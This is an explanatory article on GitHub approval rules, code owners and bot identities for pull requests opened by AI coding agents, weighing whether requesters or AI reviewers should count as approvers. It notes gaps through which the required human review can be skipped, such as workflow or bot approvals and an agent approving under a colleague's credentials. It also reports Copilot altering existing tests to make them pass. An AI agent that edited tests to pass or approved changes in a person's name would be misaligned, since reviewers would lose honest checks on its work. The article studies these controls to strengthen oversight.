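# Repository controls for pull requests written by AI agents: approvals, code owners and bot identities

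## Pull requests, approvals and the settings that govern them

Software teams keep their code in shared repositories, which store every version of every file, and many teams host them on a platform such as GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket or Azure DevOps. These platforms let an organization set conditions that a change must meet before it enters the main copy of the code. A common condition is that someone other than the writer must read and approve the change. Coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task, edit code and submit the result by themselves, now send changes through the same process, but the platforms designed most of its conditions for human writers.

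The conditions apply to pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a repository, open for review before merging (GitLab calls them "merge requests"). GitHub's *About pull requests* divides the process into five stages: creating a branch, committing changes to it, opening the pull request, discussing it with reviewers and merging it. Different settings act at different stages, as the following example shows. A company has a repository on GitHub and two developers, Ana and Ben, who both have write access. Ana notices that the billing code rounds some invoices wrongly, and she corrects it by hand.

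### From branch to open pull request

Ana starts a branch, a separate line of work that she can edit without changing the main branch. (An outsider with only read access would make a fork, a personal copy of the whole repository, and propose changes from there.) She saves her edits as commits, each of which names an author and a committer. According to the documentation for Git, the version-control program GitHub runs on, the author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for example, a volunteer mails in a patch and a core member of the project applies it. Ana is both author and committer of her correction.

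An administrator can block direct writes to the main branch by setting a rule on it. GitHub has two systems for such rules. Branch protection, the older system, applies conditions to every branch whose name matches a pattern, but only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. The newer system uses rulesets, which are named lists of rules, and several rulesets can cover the same branch. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, GitHub combines all the rules that apply to a branch and, where two set the same condition differently, enforces the stricter one. If a ruleset requires three reviews and a branch protection rule requires two, the pull request needs three. Anyone with read access to a repository can view its active rulesets, so an auditor can check them without administrator rights.

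In either system, the basic rule is that changes to the branch must arrive by pull request. This secures very little by itself. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request, so requiring approval takes an additional setting.

The account that opens a pull request is its author, even if someone else wrote the commits, and approval rules are based on that account rather than the names on the commits. Ana can open her pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until she marks it ready, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

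When a pull request is ready for review, GitHub requests reviews from the owners of the changed files if the repository has a CODEOWNERS file. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* announced this feature in 2017, well before coding agents existed. Each line of the file pairs a pattern of file names with the people or teams responsible for those files. The last matching line takes precedence, so if a line for the billing folder comes after a catch-all line, only the billing team is asked to review billing changes. Owner approval is optional unless an administrator requires it, and even then approval from any one listed owner is enough, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Administrators can also use the required reviewer rule in rulesets to require a set number of approvals from a named team when a pull request changes certain files.

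### Tests, reviews and later commits

Opening a pull request usually starts automated tests. On GitHub, these often run as workflows, which are automated jobs that developers define in files under `.github/workflows`. GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, runs them. Each pass or fail result, whether from a test run or an outside service, appears on the pull request as a status check. An administrator can require chosen checks to pass before merging. By default, GitHub then also requires the pull request's branch to include the latest changes from the branch it will merge into.

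According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission can set the state of any check in the repository, so an administrator who wants to rely on a check should specify the app that must report it. The same source notes that a skipped job reports success, even when the check is required. Since workflow files determine which jobs run and under what conditions, editing one can change what a pass means. Passing checks are also weaker evidence for a reviewer than they appear when the pull request changes the tests.

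Ben now reads Ana's correction. A reviewer on GitHub can submit a review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone with read access can review a pull request. But only approvals from reviewers with write permission count toward the required approvals, the number of approving reviews that a pull request needs before GitHub allows the merge. The company has set that number at one, so Ben's approval is enough.

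If Ben had requested changes instead, the merge would have had to wait for his approval, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Anyone with write permission can dismiss a blocking review, for example if the reviewer is on holiday. That includes Ana, unless an administrator has restricted who can dismiss reviews. She would still need an approval after dismissing Ben's review. Opening a second pull request for the same commit while the first is still open would not help, because GitHub would block both.

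Suppose that Ben approves a pull request on Monday and Ana pushes another commit (uploads it to the platform) on Tuesday. Ben's approval still holds unless the administrator has chosen otherwise, so Ana can merge code that Ben never saw. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that bugs can be introduced after the review, or an attacker can add dangerous code just before the merge.

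GitHub offers two remedies. The first is dismissal of stale approvals. GitHub records the exact difference between the two branches when Ben approves, and if a later commit changes that difference, GitHub cancels his approval and somebody must approve again. Events outside the pull request can also cancel it, such as a colleague merging related work into the main branch. The second is approval of the most recent push. Earlier approvals stand, but someone other than the last person to push must have approved the latest state. GitHub presents this second setting as a compromise for large pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissal to anyone who worries that unapproved content might enter an approved pull request.

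If Ben pushes a small fix to Ana's branch, his approval no longer satisfies the most-recent-push setting, because he is now the last person to have pushed. Ana cannot approve the pull request either, because she is its author, so they need a third colleague to approve it.

### The merge, and who can skip the conditions

Once the checks have passed and the approval is in place, the merge box at the bottom of the pull request shows that it is ready, and Ana or Ben can merge it. They can also set GitHub to merge it automatically as soon as it meets every condition. Ben's approval may then be the last thing any person does before the change reaches the main branch.

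Some people can bypass these requirements. Branch protection exempts repository administrators by default, and the company has to tick a separate box to apply the rules to them. A ruleset instead has a bypass list of those who may act without meeting its rules. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* lists roles, teams and GitHub Apps (software with its own permissions on the platform) among those who can be added. In May, GitHub (2026) added individual users, so an organization no longer has to create a team to exempt one person or service account. A narrower exemption requires its holder to open a pull request, which leaves a record, but then lets them merge it regardless of the other rules.

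Organizations differ in how many of these settings they turn on. *Branch protection rules*, a standard from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), is fairly strict. It requires a pull request, at least one approval, dismissal of stale approvals, approval of the most recent push, and passing status checks on an up-to-date branch. It also forbids any bypass of the pull request requirement, but it makes review by code owners optional ("may"). Since even this standard requires only one approval, its protection depends heavily on who is allowed to give it.

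### Why an author cannot approve

GitHub never lets authors approve their own pull requests, and no administrator has to switch this rule on. The Software Sustainability Institute, a British organization for research software, explains in its training material *Reviewing a Pull Request* that learners who try to review their own pull request can only comment, because the options to approve and to request changes are unavailable.

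The rule applies to the account that opened the pull request, which sometimes gives the wrong result even when all the contributors are people. In *Allow author to approve own PR if someone else has committed*, on GitHub's discussion forum, quilicicf described a case that came up regularly. One developer opens a pull request and falls ill, and a colleague finishes the work. The original developer returns and reads the code, which is now mostly the colleague's, but cannot approve it. The author rule lets the colleague approve it, although the most-recent-push setting would prevent that.

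GitHub's rule that authors cannot approve their own pull requests is sometimes a nuisance, but it usually works. It assumes that the author is the person who wrote the change and wants it merged, so requiring one approval brings in a second person. When the author is software, the rule bars only the software's account, and the person who set the software to work could give the one required approval. A separate GitHub rule prevents this for people who request work from GitHub's own agent.

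A user could already get around the approval requirement by having a GitHub Actions workflow submit the required approval, then merging a change that no other user had reviewed. In January GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop Actions from approving pull requests, but left such approvals permitted by default at the time to avoid breaking existing workflows. GitHub's explanation shows that the number of required approvals was meant to measure review by another user, although it only counts reviews.

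### How a coding agent enters the process

A coding agent joins the path at the branch stage, working either in a hosted environment or on the developer's own machine. GitHub's hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, gets a temporary workspace that runs on GitHub Actions, where it can explore the code, change it and run commands, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A developer can start it by assigning it an issue (a task or bug report on the platform) or by mentioning it in a comment on a pull request, and an organization can have it start automatically on a schedule or in response to an event. It pushes its commits and opens the pull request under a bot identity, a non-human account. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that it can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, that branch protections and required checks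 apply to it as they do to people, and that its commits name the developer who assigned the task as co-author. Copilot CLI, by contrast, runs on the developer's machine. GitHub describes it as a command-line tool that edits files and executes commands after asking permission. Git on that machine normally labels commits with the name and email address in the developer's settings, and GitHub uses the email address to link a commit to an account, as GitHub's *Why are my commits linked to the wrong user* explains. If the developer's credentials are also used to push the commits and open the pull request, GitHub shows the developer as the author of both.

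Agents also introduce a new role, the requester, who is the person who asked a coding agent for a change. Git stores an author and a committer for every commit but has no field for a requester, and the basic approval settings do not refer to one. The requester may have read all, some or none of the agent's changes.

In her next task, Ana is a requester. A new tax rate is coming into force, so she asks a coding agent to add it to the billing code and to add the billing tests to the workflow that runs on every pull request. The agent edits a file in the billing folder and another in `.github/workflows`, and a pull request with both edits opens against the main branch, which still requires one approval. Ana knows what the billing code is meant to do but wrote none of this change. Ben still has write permission and took no part in the request. Whether GitHub lists Ana or a bot as the author depends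 on the agent she picked. The workflow file is the more sensitive of the two because workflows can have access to secrets such as passwords and keys, so by default GitHub doesn't run workflows on its own agent's pull requests until a person allows them to run. Neither Ana nor Ben has opened the list of changed files yet.

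## The case for requiring a second person besides the requester

Suppose Ana opens the list first, finds nothing wrong and approves. If her approval meets the company's requirement, the new tax rate and the edited workflow enter the main branch without anyone else having looked at them. One position on agent pull requests is that this defeats the purpose of requiring an approval, so somebody other than the requester must give it.

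The argument starts from two reasons for not letting authors approve their own work. They want their changes merged, and they easily miss their own mistakes because they read the code with their intentions in mind. Both reasons apply to Ana, although she typed none of the code. She decided what the agent should do, and she wants it finished before the new rate comes into force. If she forgot to tell the agent about invoices that span the changeover date, she may well forget to check how the code handles them.

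Requiring a second person also guards against deliberate tampering, which would be a risk even if agents never made mistakes. If requesters can approve, anyone who has write access, or who takes over the account of someone who does, can put code of their choosing into the main branch by asking an agent to write it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for protecting software against tampering. At the highest of its four levels for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch, so that nobody can alter the software alone. An agent can't be one of the two, because SLSA's *Source requirements* defines a trusted person as a human and has a separate term, "trusted robot", for automation.

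An early version of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* also lists someone proposing a change from one account and approving it from another. Ana deceives nobody when she approves a pull request that her agent opened under a bot identity, but the change still involves two accounts and only one person.

### How many people have looked at the change

When Ana corrected the rounding by hand and Ben approved the change, two people had seen the code, Ana while writing it and Ben while reviewing it. When an agent writes the code and Ana approves it, only she has seen it, although GitHub still shows an author and an approver. If Ben also reviews the agent's change, two people have seen it.

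That last count assumes that Ana reads what the agent wrote. People who write code by hand can hardly avoid reading it, but a requester can pass an agent's work to a colleague without looking at it. Refusing to count the requester's approval therefore guarantees only one reader, someone who did not ask for the change.

### GitHub's requester rule for Copilot

GitHub built this position into Copilot cloud agent, announcing at the agent's launch in 2025 that the developer who asks for a pull request cannot approve it, so that existing review requirements would still be honored. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, accountability on the platform comes from needing a "thumbs up from another developer" before a merge, though GitHub enforces this only where an administrator requires it.

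When someone asks Copilot to create a pull request, their own approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Only people with write access can ask Copilot for a pull request, according to GitHub's page on the agent's risks, so without this requester rule every requester's approval would count. When Copilot finishes, it requests a review from the requester, who can read the changes, ask for more and submit an approval. GitHub still tells requesters to check the work thoroughly. In a repository that requires no approvals, the rule has no effect and the requester can merge the agent's work alone.

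GitHub also prevents Copilot from approving or merging its own pull request, which it opens as a draft and cannot mark ready for review. A person has to take the pull request out of draft and merge it, and the requester rule doesn't stop the requester from doing both once a colleague has approved. These limits apply to Copilot as a coding agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot code review, a separate function, can submit an approval that counts if an organization turns that option on.

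### From "cannot approve" to "does not count"

As of 23 July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* stated that people who had started a pull request by assigning an issue to Copilot could not approve it. By 30 July, the Spanish edition of the page, *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, contained the present rule that the requester can approve the pull request but the approval doesn't count. GitHub seems to have rewritten the page in late July, although the product may have changed on another date.

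Some pages kept the old description. In July 2026, GitHub's general page on approving pull requests still stated that whoever assigned Copilot to an issue cannot approve the resulting pull request. The same sentence was there in June 2025, so it is probably a leftover. The page on the agent's risks also still describes the rule as preventing the approval, and Microsoft's training material did the same in April 2026.

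Under either description, the requester's approval cannot satisfy the requirement. The difference matters to auditors because Ana's approval can now appear on a pull request without counting toward it, so an auditor who adds up the approving reviews would get a number that is too high. GitHub's list of reviewers separates approvals that affect the merge from those that don't, but GitHub does not state where a requester's approval appears.

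### Tasks that start from an issue, a chat or an automation

According to GitHub's guide to using the agent, Ana could have started her task by assigning an issue to Copilot, by typing it into Copilot Chat, or from the agents tab or her dashboard. The July 2025 wording covered only assigned issues. By May 2026 GitHub had extended it to anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, so a request through chat now has the same effect as assigning an issue.

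In the agents tab, Ana can ask Copilot for code without asking for a pull request, then open one with a click from the log of Copilot's work. GitHub's guide does not state whether she or Copilot becomes the author. If Ana is the author, the ban on authors approving their own pull requests applies. If Copilot is, the requester rule presumably applies, even though she never asked Copilot to create a pull request.

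The rule also applies to the person who made the request, even though someone else may have described the task. Suppose Ben wrote the issue about the tax rate and Ana only assigned it to Copilot. Copilot receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, so Ben's words shaped the code. GitHub counts Ben's approval but not Ana's, although Ana had less to do with the instructions.

Automations can widen this mismatch. GitHub attributes their pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them. If Ana's automation runs whenever a colleague opens an issue, and Ben opens one, Ana can't approve the resulting pull request, even though she may know nothing about the task. GitHub mentions no restriction on Ben, who described the task in the issue.

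### When several people instruct the agent

People other than the requester can give Copilot instructions after it opens a pull request. Since August 2025, it has acted only on comments from people with write access that mention @copilot, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). The comments therefore show who asked for each later change, but GitHub does not explain on its current pages what this means for approvals.

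Suppose Ana asks Copilot to create a pull request that changes a tax rate. While reviewing it, Ben asks Copilot to apply the new rate to refunds as well. Copilot pushes the refund code and Ben approves. The current rule excludes approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, so it excludes Ana. Read literally, it lets Ben's approval count, though he may be the only person who has looked at the refund code.

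The most-recent-push setting does not prevent this, because it excludes only the last account to push. Houwing, in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy*, explains that GitHub introduced it to stop people from slipping in changes during a review and approving the changes themselves. The setting would exclude Ben's approval if he had pushed the refund code from his own machine, but when Copilot pushes at his request, the last push comes from Copilot and Ben can still approve.

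GitHub addressed this case in the 30 July 2025 version of its review page. In a repository with the most-recent-push setting, the final push to a Copilot pull request needed one more approval than usual. The original requester could not give any of those approvals, but someone who had asked only for the latest change could. At Ana's company, which requires one approval, the refund code would have needed two. Ben could have given one, but someone other than him and Ana would also have had to approve the code.

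GitHub's 2026 pages on reviewing Copilot's work do not contain this passage or a replacement, so an administrator who relies on the extra approval would have to test whether it still applies.

The omission also leaves it unclear whether Ana's approval can satisfy the most-recent-push setting, even though it can't count toward the required number. For example, Ben approves on Monday, which meets the required number. On Tuesday Ana asks Copilot for another edit and approves the result herself. Ana was not the last to push, but under the 2025 wording her approval still could not satisfy the setting. The 2026 pages don't address this case. Dismissing stale approvals is safer here, since somebody other than Ana would have to approve again after Copilot's edit.

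### When a colleague asks Copilot to change a pull request

The requester rule is weakest when Copilot edits a pull request that a person opened, which it can also do. When GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) announced this feature in October, Copilot put its edits in a second pull request on top of the first, which stayed unchanged until someone merged the second into it.

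In March 2026, GitHub changed what Copilot does by default when a user asks it to change a pull request. Copilot now pushes its commits directly to the existing branch, then requests a review from whoever gave the instruction, according to GitHub's guide to the feature. It opens a second pull request only if the user asks for one, and it does not support pull requests from forks, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*.

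Suppose Ana opens a pull request with a handwritten correction to the rounding. As its author, she cannot approve it. Ben then comments, asking Copilot to rewrite the currency conversion too. Copilot pushes the new code to Ana's branch, and Ben approves the pull request. He did not open it or ask Copilot to create it, so neither the author rule nor the wording of the requester rule covers him. GitHub's guide does not specify whether his approval counts. If it does, Ben has both requested and approved the conversion code, and it can be merged even if Ana has not read it.

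The most-recent-push setting has the same gap as before, because Copilot made the last push. The 2025 passage about an extra approval concerned pull requests that Copilot had opened, so it does not settle the matter. Dismissing stale approvals doesn't help either, because Ben can wait for Copilot's commit and then approve. Asking for a separate pull request at least shows Copilot's edits on their own. Ben's approval of that pull request would not count toward Ana's, but he could still approve hers separately. GitHub counts an approval only toward the pull request where it was submitted, a rule introduced in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

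GitHub could extend the requester rule to everyone who gives Copilot an instruction. That would close the gap, but it would also stop people who had little influence on the code from approving it. For example, a reviewer who clicks "Fix with Copilot" to resolve a merge conflict (a clash between two sets of edits) could no longer approve the pull request, and a small team could lose its only available approver.

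A simpler remedy is to require two approvals. Before coding agents arrived, a user on GitHub's community forum asked, in the thread *Don't allow someone with commits in a PR to approve*, how to keep people from approving pull requests that contained their own commits. A reply warned that anyone can put another person's name on a commit, and suggested requiring approval from two people with write access. With that setting, Ben would need a third colleague to approve the conversion code. But every pull request to the branch would also need an extra reviewer, even if no agent had worked on it.

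### When the requester pushes a commit

GitHub lets requesters push their own commits to Copilot's branch. If Ana, who requested the tax change, corrects a line of it by hand, her approval still doesn't count. Ben's does, and if he approves after her push, he can read both her code and Copilot's first. If he approved before her push, his approval still stands by default, as it would on a handwritten pull request, because the requester rule determines whose approval counts but not when they must give it.

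Because Ana pushed under her own account, the most-recent-push setting and dismissal of stale approvals both work as they do without an agent. The most-recent-push setting applies regardless of the required-approvals setting, according to GitHub's announcement of the feature.

### Ana and Ben under the rule

If Ana used Copilot cloud agent for the tax change, Copilot is the author and she is the requester. She can read the billing code and the workflow file, mark the pull request ready and submit an approval, but GitHub will not allow the merge until Ben approves. He should read both files too, because his one approval covers both.

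The requester rule stops a developer from approving a pull request she asked an agent to write. If the agent opened it under her own account, she cannot approve it because she is its author, so a second person is needed in that case too. Both rules may fail to cover an outside agent with its own bot identity. If the only other person with write access is on holiday, the change has to wait, which is why small teams complain about the requester rule.

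### What the second person may not know

Ben may understand the change less well than Ana. She knows which invoices the new rate should affect, whereas he may have only the code and a short description. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement early in a task. Everything it does afterwards is consistent with the misreading, the tests pass, and the reviewer approves the code. Ben could easily approve such a change. Ana might see at once that the agent had applied the rate to the wrong invoices, but GitHub does not count her approval.

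Supporters of the rule can reply that it adds Ben's review without removing Ana's. She can still read the code, reject it or ask for changes before he spends time on it. The programmer Simon Willison argues that whoever submits code should review it first, and that a good pull request includes context to explain the change. If Ana writes in the description that the rate depends on the invoice date, Ben can notice that the code uses the payment date. He can also question an assumption that Ana has stopped noticing because she made it herself.

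This reply is convincing as long as Ana does her part, but the approval requirement can't ensure that she does, because her approval never counts toward it. Requiring two approvals would bring in another colleague, who may know no more about the tax rules than Ben. A company that wants both kinds of review has to ask requesters separately to confirm that they have read the agent's work, then have a colleague give the approval that counts.

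## The case for letting the requester approve

If Ana asks Copilot for the tax change and reads every line of the result, GitHub still doesn't count her approval. Opponents of this rule think her approval should count, and should be enough if the company requires only one. The agent wrote the code, so Ana is its first human reader, and she knows what it is meant to do. She will have to answer for the code if customers get wrong invoices, and there may be nobody else to review the change.

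Several developers and companies argue that developers are responsible for the code their agents write. Willison wants requesters to review agent code before anyone else does, and says that those who skip this step leave the real work to colleagues, who could have prompted an agent themselves. GitHub advises developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, and quotes Jon Wiggins, a machine learning engineer at Respondology, who says of agent-written code that "it's on me to clean it up". Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, comes with similar advice that developers own whatever ships under their name, no matter who or what generated it.

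None of this advice goes as far as letting the requester approve. Willison describes what should happen before a colleague looks at the code, and GitHub also wants another developer's approval. If they are right, Ana must read the agent's work, but someone else may have to read it too. *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a pull request check from the AI company Anthropic, goes further, since the check lets a pull request's author count as one of the people a policy requires.

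Supporters can also point out that GitHub puts Ana in charge of the work but doesn't count her approval. In 2025, when it changed how Copilot responds to comments, GitHub told requesters that others could leave feedback but "you get the final say" on what Copilot implements. Later that year, GitHub (2025) began listing anyone who assigns an issue to Copilot as an assignee too, partly so that colleagues can see who is working on it.

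### What a requester can catch

Stephen Toub, a .NET engineer at Microsoft, described on the company's developer blog how his team used Copilot's coding agent for ten months in dotnet/runtime, .NET's core repository. By March 2026 the agent had opened 878 pull requests there, all at a maintainer's request, and the team had merged 535. Toub's job changed from writing code to reviewing it. From October to March, Copilot opened 77% of his pull requests in that repository.

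Some of Toub's reviews changed the outcome. He once assigned Copilot an issue that proposed rejecting certain search patterns as invalid. Copilot made the change neatly, but it had to alter existing tests to get them to pass, and when Toub read those tests he realized the old behavior was deliberate. He closed the pull request and the issue. Another time, he asked Copilot to remove some obsolete settings from the whole repository, noticed that Copilot had searched only part of it, and asked it to find the rest.

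In both cases the requester, Toub, did what a reviewer is supposed to do. It helped that he knew the code well and how far the cleanup was meant to reach. A colleague who saw only the edited files might not have realized that others were missing. But Toub picked these examples himself and is one of the repository's most active reviewers, so they show what an expert requester can catch rather than what requesters usually catch.

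### Teams of one, two and five

Developers were complaining about having no second reviewer before coding agents existed. In the GitHub community thread *Allow code owners to review their own PRs*, one participant worried about a developer who has to fix an incident outside working hours and can't approve the fix. Another asked for a workaround for a small team. On the forum of Atlassian, which makes Bitbucket, rohan_martin wrote in *Only default reviewer can't merge own PR when approval required* (2023) that he was the only full-time technical person at a startup. He wanted to keep contractors from merging without his approval, but the same setting blocked his own work. All three objected to the ban on authors approving their own pull requests, and the requester rule puts them in the same position when they use Copilot.

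The burden of the rule depends on the size of the team and the number of pull requests. Suppose each person on a team has write access and asks Copilot for ten pull requests a week, and the main branch requires one approval. Ten is high but plausible. Stark (2026) reports in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that engineers at Ona, a company that sells coding agents, average 10.8 pull requests each per week.

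| People on the team | Agent pull requests a week | Approvals needed from colleagues | If one person is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10, with nobody to give them | No work is under way |
| 2 | 20 | 20, or 10 per person | The other person's 10 have to wait |
| 5 | 50 | 50, or 10 per person | The other four can still approve each other's 40 |

A developer working alone can't merge any of her ten Copilot pull requests. She would have had this problem before she used Copilot, because she can't approve her handwritten pull requests either. She has probably dropped the approval requirement already, in which case the requester rule doesn't affect her.

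With two people, the rule adds 20 reviews a week to the reading that requesters should be doing anyway, and when one person is on holiday, nobody can approve the other's pull requests. With five people, somebody can nearly always approve, but the load on each person is no lighter because each still reviews as many pull requests as they request.

Toub estimates that a complex agent pull request takes at least 30 to 60 minutes to review, so ten of them a week would take each person five to ten hours. Simple ones are much quicker. He reviewed one small fix in about ten minutes, so ten like it would take less than two hours.

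These figures also apply only if anyone on the team can review any pull request. If only Ben understands the billing code, and all the pull requests touch it, he has to review 40 a week for the other four, which would take at least 20 hours if they were complex. A senior engineer described a milder version on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming. Within weeks of widespread AI use at work, the engineer's review queue had doubled and then tripled, and the team could work only as fast as one person could read.

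A pull request needs the same number of approvals from colleagues whether a person or an agent writes it, but agents add to the reviewing work because they produce more pull requests. GitHub warns that a developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, while the capacity for human review has not kept up. On a flight in January 2026, Toub used agents to open nine pull requests from his phone, and he estimated that his colleagues would need five to nine hours to review them. A week later three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't got to them despite his repeated reminders.

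### What teams do instead

A team that can't find a second reader can lower the number of required approvals to zero. Wullems (2025), the only contributor to a small open source application, wanted to keep using pull requests to track his changes but turned off the required approval. This gives up very little for someone working alone but much more in a larger team, because the number applies to every pull request to the branch, including handwritten ones and those from other bots. No one, including the requester, then has to read any of them.

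Developers can also run an agent on their own machine and open the pull request under their own account. The developer is then the author and still needs someone else to approve it. Toub uses local agents because they suit work that needs a lot of back-and-forth. With this approach, the team loses the record that an agent was involved, as well as GitHub's default of holding back workflows on Copilot's pull requests. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, warns that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's credentials from that person. An agent with Ben's credentials could therefore approve Ana's pull request in his name.

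Administrators can merge without approval where the rules exempt them. In the GitHub thread, one participant wanted administrators to wait for automated checks like everyone else. But the setting that enforces this would also require them to get approval from another code owner, which the team couldn't manage. So the team left its administrators exempt from both, and they can merge code that has failed its tests.

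The remaining option is to let a bot approve. Someone in the same thread was willing to install an automated action that would review on a code owner's behalf if there was no other solution. Stark's team let an AI agent approve changes that it classed as low-risk, and after four weeks the median wait for a first approval had fallen from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. But a team can lose the guarantee that a human reads each change. If the bot gives the only required approval, Ana can merge the tax change without opening it.

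These points strengthen the case for counting the requester's approval, at least in small teams. If the alternative is to require no approval, counting Ana's is safer. She would have to approve the pull request under her own name, the tests would still have to pass, and GitHub could cancel her approval if the code changed afterwards. GitHub can't make her read the code, but that would also be true of Ben.

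Some teams may already be able to let the requester approve, because the ban on authors approving their own pull requests doesn't affect the requester when the author is a bot. When Anthropic's Claude takes on a task, Anthropic has it return the change as a draft in the requester's review queue, under Claude's own GitHub identity. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that ordinary branch protection applies to Devin and that human engineers approve its pull requests.

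### How independent the requester's reading is

Ana didn't write the agent's code, so she is about as likely as Ben to notice a misplaced decimal point in it. But she is less likely than he is to notice something she left out of the request, such as the invoices that span the changeover date.

The more a requester tells the agent, the less independent their review becomes. Toub once gave Copilot his theory about the cause of an intermittent fault, along with a rough solution. Copilot confirmed the theory and wrote the fix. This was the small fix he reviewed in only ten minutes, because he already knew what to look for. If his theory had been wrong, he would have had difficulty noticing.

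But a second person doesn't always notice what a request leaves out. One of Toub's colleagues reported a bug in how .NET decodes a common text format, and Toub assigned it to Copilot a few minutes later. Copilot correctly fixed the reported case, reviewers asked for more tests, and the team merged the change. The colleague realized only afterwards that the bug had other variations, which neither the request nor the review had covered.

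If Ana starts ten complex tasks a week, reading the results properly takes her five to ten hours, the same as it would take Ben. Letting her approve them saves Ben's time and removes the wait for his review, but if it also saves her time, she is probably not reading them carefully.

### When the requester wrote the tests or edited the code

Suppose Ana writes the billing tests herself and leaves the rest to the agent. Her tests can catch the agent's mistakes, and they give her a better reason to trust its code than a quick read would. But they come from the same understanding of the tax rules as her request. If she forgot the changeover date in the request, she probably forgot it in the tests too, so the tests don't replace a second person's review.

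Ana's knowledge matters more when the agent writes the tests. Toub warns that Copilot can write tests that treat an existing bug as correct behavior, so a later fix looks like a new bug. Almost two-thirds of the lines Copilot added in the merged pull requests were test code. A reviewer has to know the right answer to spot a bad test, and Ana is more likely than Ben to know which rate belongs on an invoice.

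The case for letting the requester approve is much weaker if she has edited the agent's commits, because she is then approving code she wrote, and all the reasons for not letting authors approve their own work apply to her. In Toub's repository, people had pushed commits to 52% of the merged Copilot pull requests, whereas only about 10% of merged human pull requests contained commits from someone other than the author. Toub doesn't report how many of these people were the requesters. A team could reasonably count a requester's approval only if she has pushed nothing to the branch, but in a repository like his, that rule could disqualify her approval on up to about half of the merged agent pull requests.

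### The reply from those who want a second person

Supporters of the requester rule can accept that Ana is responsible for the change and still want Ben to read it. Her responsibility gives her a reason to be careful but doesn't help her see what she has overlooked. It also doesn't deter someone who has stolen her account, because that person won't have to answer for the change.

GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) bases the need for review on separation of duties, which also underlies SLSA's two-person requirement. By that standard, it doesn't matter how well Ana knows the tax rules. The security company Palo Alto Networks' *Requestors allowed to self-approve pull requests on default branch* rates letting people approve pull requests they opened as a medium-severity problem. Anyone who can do this needs one fewer reviewer, which means no other reviewer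 when only one approval is required.

Counting the requester's approval would also make agent code easier to merge than handwritten code. Ana would need Ben's approval if she corrected a line of the billing code herself, but not if she asked an agent to make the same correction. Developers in a hurry would have a reason to use an agent even for changes they had already worked out.

Compliance standards leave some room for small teams. According to a4al6a's *Four Eyes Without Pull Requests*, the security standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2 require organizations to authorize and test changes, but neither mentions pull requests. Teams choose their own form of review, and an auditor judges whether it is good enough. Among other options, a4al6a suggests that two people work on a change together. Ana and Ben could do something similar by going through the agent's code in one sitting. She could explain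 which invoices the new rate affects, and he could ask about the ones she hadn't mentioned and then give the approval that GitHub counts.

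## The case for letting an AI reviewer give a required approval

A person still has to look at every pull request, whether Ben reads the agent's code alone or with Ana. Some developers and vendors think teams can't keep this up once agents write most of the code. They want each team to write down which changes are routine, let an AI reviewer approve those, and have people read the rest. For this to work, the platform has to count machine approvals, which are approving reviews from an AI reviewer or other bot.

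One argument is speed. When Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for handling pull requests, it argued that people could easily approve every change as long as people also wrote every line, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Claude now writes most of the code on the team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company wanted the later steps to move as fast. Mirage's engineers report in *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* that they raised their throughput of code changes by 146% in a year, adjusted for headcount. They had to rework their architecture, development process and release tooling to cope, and human review was then the one problem left.

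The other argument is that AI approval would let reviewers give more attention to risky pull requests. Zakariasson (2026), in *Agentic codeowners*, points out that rules based on file paths can require as much review for a safe cleanup of 50 files as for a three-line change to critical code. Low-risk pull requests sat in queues, and risky ones got too little attention because reviewers had too many to read. His team built a system that estimates the risk of each pull request, approves the low-risk ones and sends the others to a suitable reviewer. In *Let the Agent Merge*, Kabuika proposes letting the coding agent review its own work and approve it when confidence is high, while people define the product change, review the architecture and set the risk policy.

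Suppose Ben reviews ten agent pull requests a week, and seven of them change only documentation. If an AI reviewer approved those seven, he could spend more time on the three that affect customers. But someone or something has to sort the changes before review. Ana's tax rate change looks minor by size because it changes a single number, but a mistake in it would affect every invoice that uses the rate.

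### From loophole to feature

Machine approvals are older than AI reviewers. In January 2022, GitHub introduced a workflow setting called "Allow GitHub Actions reviews to count towards required approval", which an organization's administrator can turn off.

An AI reviewer's approval is better evidence that a change is sound than a workflow's approval, because the AI reviewer examines the code and a workflow doesn't have to. But if GitHub counts the AI reviewer's approval, Ana can again merge a change that no other user has reviewed, which the 2022 setting was meant to prevent.

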